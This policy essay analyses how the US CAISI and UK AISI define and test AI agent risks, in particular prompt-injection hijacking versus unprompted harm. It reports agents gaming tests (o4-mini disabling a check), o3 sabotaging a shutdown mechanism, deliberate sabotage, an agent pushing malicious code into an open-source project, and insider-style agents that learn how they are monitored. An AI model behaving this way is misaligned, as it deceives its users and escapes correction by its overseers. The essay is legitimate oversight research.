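Kyle was talking about countries when he said, in the speech and the letter, that "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from." He went on to say that he had told AISI to test models from any jurisdiction, open or closed. The line is easy to misread as a promise to study every cause of harm.

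None of the four texts mentions agent hijacking. The speech comes closest, with a warning that every model AISI had tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards. Those attacks help a malicious user get forbidden answers from a model, whereas hijacking turns an innocent user's agent against her. Kyle's texts therefore give AISI a clearer reason to study unprompted harm than hijacking, although AISI's red-teamers had by then helped with the American hijacking study.

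AISI set out its research agenda in May 2025. According to techUK (2025), the agenda covered risks from models' own autonomous behaviour, along with widespread disruption to society and AI's power to influence or manipulate opinion. AISI's research areas include alignment, which aims to make a model pursue the objectives its developers intend, and control, which is meant for cases where alignment may have failed and looks for ways to stop a misaligned model from doing serious damage.

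Both mandates involve trying to fix problems as well as measure them. The UK's AI Security Institute describes its purpose as understanding advanced AI risks "and solutions", and in June 2026 it listed more than £15 million in grants for research on solutions. An institute that works on solutions has a reason to find out why a model misbehaves, while a body that only certified products might not need to know.

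### Demonstrable risks, foreign models and adoption

In a June 2025 statement, the Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It also told CAISI to assess foreign adversaries' AI systems, including for backdoors and other covert malicious behaviour. The statement didn't mention alignment or loss of control.

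It also gave CAISI a service to perform for companies. The American National Standards Institute's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes CAISI as industry's primary contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Customers worry about attackers, so a company that wants them to trust its agent has more use for a hijacking test than for a government report that its model attacks strangers unprompted.

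The word "demonstrable" is open to interpretation. A tester can demonstrate that a model is able to break into a network by having it break into one. In June 2025 it was much harder to demonstrate that a model would do so unasked, because most of the evidence came from contrived scenarios such as the simulated blackmail. The transcripts from July 2026 would count as a demonstration by any ordinary standard, so the same wording covers more now than it did when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued it.

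President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate leading American models for national security risks and to study Chinese ones, which led to the DeepSeek evaluation. The plan also said that large organisations were adopting AI too slowly.

The plan did include research close to alignment. It proposed a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack, which the Pentagon's research agency would lead with CAISI's help. According to the plan, developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and therefore hard to rely on in defence. Kyle had described the same unpredictability as a possible catastrophe, but the American plan treated it mainly as an obstacle to using the technology.

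### The three classes of January 2026

CAISI gave its most detailed account of what makes an agent a security risk in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). CAISI published this request for public advice on 8 January in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It set aside the flaws that agents share with other software, such as a faulty login system, and divided the risks that come from the model into three classes.

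The first class is adversarial attacks, in which an attacker feeds the model hostile data. This can happen while the agent is working, as in hijacking, or during training, as in data poisoning, which corrupts the material the model learns from.

The second class is backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that somebody has deliberately built into a model, usually to respond to a particular trigger. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary testing may never reveal the backdoor.

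The third class contains models that nobody has tampered with but whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties that security specialists have long sought to protect. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the information. Integrity means that nobody can improperly change the information or the system. Availability means that authorised people can use both when they need them.

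CAISI gave specification gaming and the pursuit of misaligned objectives as two examples of how an untampered model might threaten security. Specification gaming means satisfying the stated goal without achieving what people wanted. CNAS (2026) describes a robotic arm that was supposed to learn to grasp an object using feedback from people watching through a camera. It instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to them.

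Hamin and Edelman use a related term, reward hacking, for the same behaviour when a model learns it in training. Some of the cheating they found in CAISI's records had the same form. For example, o4-mini switched off a check and left the bug in place.

The boundary between the first two classes isn't firm. The notice put data poisoning in the first class, but NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, the announcement released four days later, put poisoned models in the second, with insecure models. The announcement kept the third class but described it more clearly, as the risk that models may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". This excludes the case where a planted email hijacks the bookkeeper's agent, even though nobody has tampered with the model.

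### What fits in the third class

The third class is the nearest thing in the American texts of early 2026 to an official place for model-initiated harm, but the two don't match exactly. The bookkeeper's agent can show where they differ:

| What the agent does | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Obeys a planted email and sends client records to the attacker | First class |
| Sends out records when an invoice contains a phrase that somebody trained the model to react to | Second class |
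| Sends the records to a forbidden outside converter to meet a deadline | Third class (confidentiality) |
| Changes entries in the accounts so that a check on the totals passes | Third class (integrity) |
| Deletes a colleague's files to make room for its own | Third class (availability) |
| Invents a rival's offer to get a lower price from a supplier | None |

Changing the accounts is also specification gaming, because the totals now pass the check and the accounts are wrong.

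The invented offer is unprompted and costs the supplier money, but it leaks no information, changes no records, and leaves every system working. An institute that defined unprompted harm only by the third class would have no reason to test for this kind of lie, even if it became common.

AISI's sabotage tests are harder to classify. An agent that deliberately writes useless training examples has permission to write the file, so on a strict reading it hasn't made an improper change. On a looser reading, the file has lost its integrity because it no longer contains what its owner thinks it does. Either reading is possible because CAISI didn't define the three properties in the notice.

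Mythos 5's attack on the open-source project fits CAISI's definition more easily, since it was an attempt to get malicious code into somebody else's software. CAISI didn't limit the threat to the agent operator's systems, and it also asked about agents' dealings with people who don't use them.

The notice mostly excludes misuse. CAISI asked respondents not to comment on people using agents to carry out cyberattacks, which NIST covers in separate draft guidelines for developers. CAISI also limited the notice to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which excludes ordinary chatbots.

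The third class got less attention in the rest of the notice. None of CAISI's 24 lettered questions mentioned specification gaming or misaligned objectives, and one mentioned prompt injection. The only CAISI research the notice cited was the hijacking study, although CAISI had published its findings on cheating some weeks earlier. Many of the questions still apply to unprompted harm, such as those on restricting what an agent can reach and undoing its unwanted actions, because those measures work whatever the cause.

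CAISI also gave mixed reasons for wanting the information. It warned that insecure agents might contribute to catastrophic harm, for example through chemical or biological weapons, and that insecurity could slow the adoption of agents and so hold back American competitiveness. Although CAISI's name no longer included the word "safety", it relied for legal authority on a statute that directs NIST to support research on the safety of AI systems as well as their resistance to attack.

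### What the respondents made of it

In May 2026, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) as NIST AI 800-5. According to the summary, respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. The abstract reports these views about agent security in general, without separating the third class from the other two.

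Wallsten and Lam (2026) independently reviewed more than 80 substantive responses for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, in *Securing AI Agent Systems*. They found a consensus that indirect prompt injection was the leading threat. The most common recommendation was to extend NIST's existing security frameworks to cover agents rather than build a new one.

Companies that sell security products or use agents at work could be expected to answer this way, since they have known about attackers for decades and already budget for defending against them. The consensus shows what worried respondents in March 2026, before that summer's incidents. It is weaker evidence about which threat was larger.

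Some respondents asked for more than protection from attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, urged CAISI in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) to develop rigorous ways to measure both agents' resistance to prompt injection and their reliability. In *Agent Security RFI*, CNAS pointed out that an agent's behaviour comes from what the model has learned rather than from explicit code, so nobody can fully specify it in advance or patch it like ordinary software.

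Wallsten and Lam also report Anthropic and Microsoft's objection that the definitions of a security incident in federal security law and NIST's guidance don't suit an authorised agent that causes harm. The bookkeeper had given her agent access to the records and permission to send email, so an investigator looking for a break-in wouldn't find one.

### Princeton's case for including unreliability

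The Princeton researchers addressed the third class and expected most other respondents to concentrate on the first two. They objected to CAISI's examples. They wrote that an agent "need not be misaligned to pose a threat", because it may behave differently each time it runs.

Their example is an airline's customer service agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice. They call this a security vulnerability because the agent enforces the airline's policy inconsistently. The argument becomes clearer from the point of view of a customer who doesn't qualify for the refund. If each request has a 60 percent chance of approval, and the requests are independent, the chance of at least one approval in three is

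1 − 0.4³ = 0.936

or about 94 percent. The customer needs no planted text and no technical skill, and just has to keep asking. CAISI's hijacking study had found that persistence also helps attackers, though much less evenly.

The researchers based their case on a study of 14 leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs. They measured four aspects of reliability:

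- consistency, or whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task;
- robustness, or whether it copes with small changes in its instructions and surroundings;
- predictability, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail;
- safety, or how often it breaks explicit limits and how much harm results.

Agents often handled technical faults well, such as a service failing to respond, but could fail when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the models became much more accurate on standard tests but only slightly more reliable. Larger models were sometimes less consistent than smaller ones, apparently because they had more ways to approach a task.

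How much this matters depends on whether a person checks the work. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time can be useful to a programmer who reads what it writes. The Princeton researchers think that an agent running unsupervised in critical infrastructure would need to succeed between 99.9 and 99.999 percent of the time, which no current agent comes near. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a week would fail 100 times a week at 90 percent, once a week at 99.9 percent, and about once every two years at 99.999 percent.

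They borrow the underlying idea from older fields of engineering. Car makers, for instance, test for situations in which every part works as designed and the car still does something dangerous. They would include such a failure in a safety report even if no one had sabotaged the car.

CAISI's wording already supports much of this. Its third class covers the behaviour of untampered models, with specification gaming and misaligned objectives only as examples. The bookkeeper's agent breaches confidentiality when it sends records to the wrong Anna, whether by mistake or by taking a shortcut. The Princeton researchers mostly want CAISI to apply its definition literally and measure what it covers.

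A literal reading has the drawback of covering nearly everything. If any inconsistent decision counts as a security risk, a tester with a small budget could spend all of it testing refund decisions. A single reliability score could also hide a rare but deliberate attack among hundreds of harmless mistakes. The researchers partly address this problem by measuring the severity of failures separately from their frequency. To distinguish mistakes from shortcuts, CAISI would still have to record why the agent failed.

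### An insider who breaks no rules

Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, argued for widening the class in another direction. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from advanced AI, he focused more on capable agents than on careless ones.

Mallah's main example is what he calls a synthetic insider threat, in which an agent with legitimate access pursues a misaligned objective through a series of steps, each of which it is allowed to take. The bookkeeper's agent might copy a few more client details into its own notes every week, or gradually leave certain facts out of its summaries, and no single step would set off an alarm. Mallah adds that an agent that can navigate a complicated organisation can also work out how that organisation monitors it.

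CAISI's third class already includes misaligned objectives, so it arguably covers the insider too. Mallah's example challenges the usual way of testing for such an insider, because a test that checks for forbidden actions will pass an agent that never takes one. He therefore wants testers to watch agents covertly for long periods under realistic conditions, looking for signs such as an agent gradually collecting more data and login credentials than its work requires.

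Mallah's proposal would be expensive, and somebody would have to decide how much accumulation is suspicious, since a good human bookkeeper also learns more about her clients every year. AISI's sabotage scenarios are closer to the proposal than a hijacking test is, because the graders check whether an agent has deliberately done permitted work badly. But those runs are far shorter than the observation he proposes.

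He also wants CAISI to consider harm that no single agent causes. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, groups of agents reportedly created a religion, hired people and wrote new malware, none of which their designers had intended. If harm comes from the interaction between agents, a tester could examine each one separately and pass them all. CAISI had asked about multi-agent systems, but it defined the third class by the behaviour of models, which makes such harm easy to miss. It would be useful to know how much of this activity people had encouraged, because an agent that follows its owner's suggestion isn't acting unprompted.

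Some of Mallah's evidence is open to dispute. He cites Palisade Research's finding that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 tests, and treats such results as the minimum that guidelines should assume. Summerfield and colleagues had already criticised tests of this kind for giving models conflicting instructions.

He also argues that nobody can claim an evaluation is valid unless it controls for whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. This is a sensible requirement for reassuring results but too strict as a general rule, because testers can still learn something when an agent misbehaves while suspecting a test.

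The Princeton proposal calls for repeating ordinary tasks many times, with explicit limits, and counting the failures, while the Future of Life proposal calls for long observation of a few very capable agents that may be hiding something. CAISI's third class is broad enough to include both kinds of testing, but a centre with $10 million a year could hardly do both well.

### What changed during 2026

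Britain's AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July. US politicians proposed or made several changes to CAISI, most of which concerned its name, funding and leadership more than its definition of a risk.

In June, the House of Representatives' science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish CAISI in law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would replace "Standards" with "Security" in the centre's name, making it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would also authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought this was too little for the centre's many responsibilities. He proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment so that members could settle the figure later. The committee also approved a bill that would have NIST set up a voluntary programme to track flaws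 and vulnerabilities in AI systems.

A month later, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months in the job, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was to take over temporarily, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Fall's predecessor had lasted only days, according to the Associated Press report in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations.

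President Trump's September order then replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the centre's name. Only the vocabulary seems to have changed. The centre's web page kept the instruction to focus on demonstrable risks under the new name. NIST updated its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order, and the page still describes the work as research, testing, standards and best practice.

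The president's new Super Intelligence Force could matter more. La Nación reports that the White House confirmed he had formally established it, and that he had also asked his science advisers for a report on the risks. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, whose staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could alter or soften findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Either could change which risks the centre studies, even if its mandate stays the same.

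The change most relevant to unprompted harm came in October, in the voluntary practices on incidents that the centre wrote with two security agencies. They cover significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls, even unwritten ones. This partly answers Anthropic and Microsoft, because an investigator no longer has to find a break-in. The practices also cover more than January's third class. If the bookkeeper's firm has a policy of dealing honestly with suppliers, an agent that invents a rival's offer has compromised that policy, and the lie could count if its effects were significant enough.

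## What the choice of tests shows about the mandates

CAISI has published hijacking scores for several models, while AISI has published both hijacking results and rates of unprompted harm. To conclude from this that the American mandate excludes unprompted harm and the British one includes it, one would have to show that the published tests really divide this way and that the mandates are the reason.

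### What each body has published

Besides the hijacking, sabotage and cheating studies, both bodies publish capability tests of agents. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, covered hacking, programming, science and maths. AISI released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to test whether agents can break out of isolated environments. In July 2026 the two bodies jointly assessed a newer Kimi model, K3.

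The table sorts the main tests from January 2025 to December 2026 by who supplied the harmful goal.

| Who supplied the harmful goal | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker, played by the tester | Hijacking study (January 2025), DeepSeek (September 2025), Gray Swan contest (early 2026), GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Contributions to the hijacking study and the contest, international exercise (July 2025) |
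| Nobody | Cheating in old test records (November 2025) | Sabotage tests (November 2025, April 2026), simulated workplaces (April 2026), cheating and the incident (July 2026), supply-chain simulations (September and October 2026) |
| The tester, as the assignment | Kimi K2 Thinking, Kimi K3 with AISI | RepliBench, SandboxEscapeBench, cyber ranges, Kimi K3 with CAISI |

CAISI's entry in the second row contradicts the simple version of the premise. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman counted tricks that nobody had told the agents to use, although they cared mainly about how the tricks affected the scores.

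AISI's published record on hijacking is also smaller than it appears. As of late October 2026, its blog had no post devoted to hijacking. The hijacking results that carry AISI's name come from CAISI's study, Gray Swan's contest and the international exercise, in which Singapore led the work on planted instructions.

CAISI doesn't appear to have published a test of unprompted conduct since the incidents of summer 2026, though it has published other work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that the data company Scale released in October. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asks for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that AI gives a person. The Associated Press report that the centre had stopped publishing its research therefore seems to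 be about test results rather than guidance.

The difference between CAISI and AISI is one of emphasis. CAISI has led the work on hijacking, and AISI has led the work on harmful actions that agents take unprompted.

### What the dates rule out

The US institute published its hijacking study on 17 January 2025, while it still had "safety" in its name. That was three days before President Trump took office and more than four months before the Commerce Department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", so the new mandate can't have been the staff's reason for choosing hijacking.

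The mandate may still explain why the work continued. CAISI updated the study in December 2025, and it now carries the institute's new name. By early 2026 CAISI was calling hijacking "a key area of focus". The new management could have dropped the subject if it disliked it, as it dropped other parts of the old institute's remit.

The lack of American propensity tests also predates the mandate. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November, and OpenAI's o1, on 18 December. AISI published its first alignment evaluations of named commercial models almost a year later, which suggests that neither joint evaluation included a propensity test. If so, the institutes hadn't published one even when the American institute had a broader remit and its British partner was interested in loss of control. Removing "safety" from the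 American institute's name can't explain why there were no such tests before the change, though it might explain why the centre didn't start them later.

Britain's AISI published its first sabotage tests nine months after it took the name "security" in February 2025, the reverse of the order its names suggest. It had planned research on loss of control before the change and continued it afterwards. In March 2025 it set out its approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control, and in April it published a paper on how to evaluate control measures for agents.

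AISI's sabotage results, published on 26 November 2025, and CAISI's pages on cheating, dated 28 November, are the two bodies' most similar work. Both bodies had searched transcripts for things that agents did unasked. AISI asked whether a model had deliberately undermined its task, while CAISI, as NIST's *Background* to the cheating study makes clear, asked whether the measurement was still valid.

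This is better evidence of a difference in outlook than the two bodies' names are, because both studied similar material at the same time. But it is only one pair of studies, and anyone cleaning up capability scores, as CAISI was, would have asked CAISI's question.

### What they measure together

The two bodies' publications from July 2026 offer another comparison. CAISI measured hijacking in GLM-5.2, and AISI reported on cheating. They also jointly published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Kimi K3's release.

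One part of the assessment used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw, tries to turn it into a working attack, and scores for each milestone it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The last milestone is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. Kimi K3 never reached it, while the strongest models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

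The other part used The Last Ones, a cyber range with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models.

The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks when asked, which is a finding about misuse. The assessment contains no hijacking score and no rate of cheating or unsanctioned action.

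The testers had only a week, and the way Kimi K3 was hosted also forced them to be selective, so the omissions are weak evidence of their priorities. They started with what the model could do when told to attack, which suggests that this was a priority. Both governments name cyber attacks as a danger, so these tests fell within both bodies' mandates.

The work also produced transcripts of an agent trying to hack a network. AISI had just reported finding cheating in transcripts of this kind. The two bodies could have searched the new ones for out-of-scope actions, but if they did, they didn't publish the result.

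### Explanations other than the mandate

Hijacking is easier to score than sabotage because a short program can do the scoring, whereas somebody has to decide what the agent was trying to do to score sabotage. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that sabotage results are also easy to misread because researchers often stage the situation.

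This is a good explanation for why the US institute began with hijacking, but a weaker one for why it kept focusing on it. By November 2025 CAISI was already searching transcripts for cheating, and it could have used the same method to check whether an agent had acted outside its permitted limits, as AISI later did.

Access to models may also explain the choice of tests. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Evaluation Awareness* lists CAISI among the evaluators that lack the time and model access for rigorous testing. AISI's sabotage tests depended on cooperation from Anthropic, which supplied unreleased models and let the testers read the models' full reasoning.

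CAISI also has access to unreleased American models, but its agreements with developers may limit what it can say about them. The model assessments it published between September 2025 and July 2026 all covered Chinese models (DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3), with American ones for comparison. An access agreement can't explain the choice of tests for DeepSeek's models, though, because their weights were public and CAISI could have run a sabotage test on them without anyone's permission.

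Secrecy makes the American record even harder to interpret. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported in August that the administration hadn't said publicly what its testing framework contained. In November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the White House declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. It is therefore unclear whether the framework includes tests of unprompted harm.

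A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence from missing publications is. Suppose CAISI has run three propensity evaluations, and that it publishes one in six of its evaluations, chosen at random. The chance that all three remain unpublished is

(5/6)³ ≈ 0.58

The chance of seeing no published propensity evaluation is 1 if CAISI has run none and 0.58 if it has run three. The absence of one therefore favours "it ran none" over "it ran three" by less than two to one. These numbers are invented, and CAISI is unlikely to choose at random which evaluations to publish. If it is more inclined to hold back alarming results about American models, the absence is even weaker evidence. Even if CAISI has run none, that doesn't mean its mandate forbids them.

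CAISI's budget is about an eighth of AISI's. A small budget explains why a body publishes fewer tests, but it doesn't by itself favour hijacking over sabotage. It may do so indirectly, by encouraging a body to repeat the kind of test it started with, since that costs less than developing a new one. CAISI had already fixed AgentDojo's bugs and written new tasks for it before it had to evaluate DeepSeek. AISI similarly built its later sabotage tests and its supply-chain simulations on Petri, which it had first adapted in 2025.

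The two may also be dividing the work. Since April 2024 they have had an agreement to test models jointly and share findings, so neither has to cover everything itself. Dividing the work would fit the table, in which AISI helps with hijacking tests but never leads them. But no published document assigns hijacking to one and unprompted harm to the other, so this is a guess.

### A buyer's guide to agents

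The best explanation for CAISI's choices is that it has been serving companies that want to use AI. In March 2026, slides from NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas as the adoption of AI in the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list did not include alignment. Three days earlier, CNAS had recommended that CAISI include alignment among its focus areas, along with abilities such as strategic deception and hidden communication, which suggests that outsiders did not think CAISI was already doing so.

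A company choosing between two agents can use a ranking of hijacking rates, and CAISI says that comparing models' security can inform users about the risks of models they might adopt. An unprompted-harm rate is harder for buyers to use because it depends so much on the situation the tester chose. It might also become misleading over time. CNAS warns that if government evaluations punish a model for incriminating reasoning, developers have an incentive to train models to hide the reasoning without changing the behaviour. Nothing suggests that CAISI held back results for this reason, but it is a reason to be careful about publishing rankings.

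CAISI's mandate probably helps to explain its emphasis on hijacking. Serving buyers isn't really a competing explanation, since the Commerce Department had told CAISI to work with industry and the action plan had described slow adoption as a problem. But the emphasis on hijacking doesn't show that unprompted harm is outside the mandate.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, is strong evidence that model-initiated harm falls within the agencies' mandates. It covers only actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. A footnote says that actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed, so the agencies wouldn't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The examples include moving machinery and making payments without authorisation, as well as hacking. The National Law Review's *When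 the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the document draws on the centre's experience of running secure tests of frontier models. According to The Vanguard USA, the practices also ask companies to voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to the centre. The centre may therefore learn about unprompted harm without testing for it.

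NIST plans further, similar guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that a revised version of NIST's main guide to incident response may have one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. This would separate hijacking from unprompted harm but group unprompted harm with misuse.

This shows that a body told to focus on demonstrable risks could take up unprompted harm without a new law or mandate, once somebody had demonstrated the risk. All of it came after the summer's incidents, so it can't show what CAISI's staff thought their job was in 2025.

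### How much AISI found by accident

AISI published seven blog posts on unprompted conduct by agents between November 2025 and October 2026. The three from November and April report tests that AISI designed to study such conduct. The four from July onwards all stem from cyber capability tests. AISI found cheating in the records of those tests, then the incident occurred during another one, and AISI then built simulations to investigate what had happened.

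CAISI had also found cheating in records of capability tests, so the two bodies discovered the problem in much the same way, but they responded differently. CAISI tightened its rules and limited internet access, which made the conduct less likely to recur in its tests. After the incident, AISI took precautions too, but it also re-created the conduct to measure it. Their responses are better evidence of what each body was trying to learn than the original discoveries are, although AISI had a much more alarming case to follow up and far more money to do so.

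AISI described the agents' conduct in July as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". In the same post, it admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time.

The claim poorly describes that evaluation, which AISI was running to compare two cyber ranges. At the start of the post, AISI describes its role as evaluating what models can do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. Any organisation in AISI's position would also have had a motive to present an embarrassing accident as a discovery. AISI says it surfaced the behaviour in a controlled evaluation, but one of the safeguards that worked was a maintainer outside AISI refusing to accept the malicious code.

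The claim is more reasonable as a description of the institute. AISI had been testing for sabotage since the previous year. On 23 July, two days before the evaluation started, it published lessons from trying to defeat the monitors that AI companies use on their own agents. AISI evidently had people who knew how to watch for this kind of conduct, but it hadn't put such a monitor on its cyber tests. That looks more like a failure to connect two lines of work than a sign that unprompted harm was outside its remit.

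AISI's next actions are better evidence than its statements. It added live monitoring and began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. CAISI had searched its own records in 2025 to check whether its scores were sound. AISI's audit could show whether agents had been going out of bounds in its capability tests well before July.
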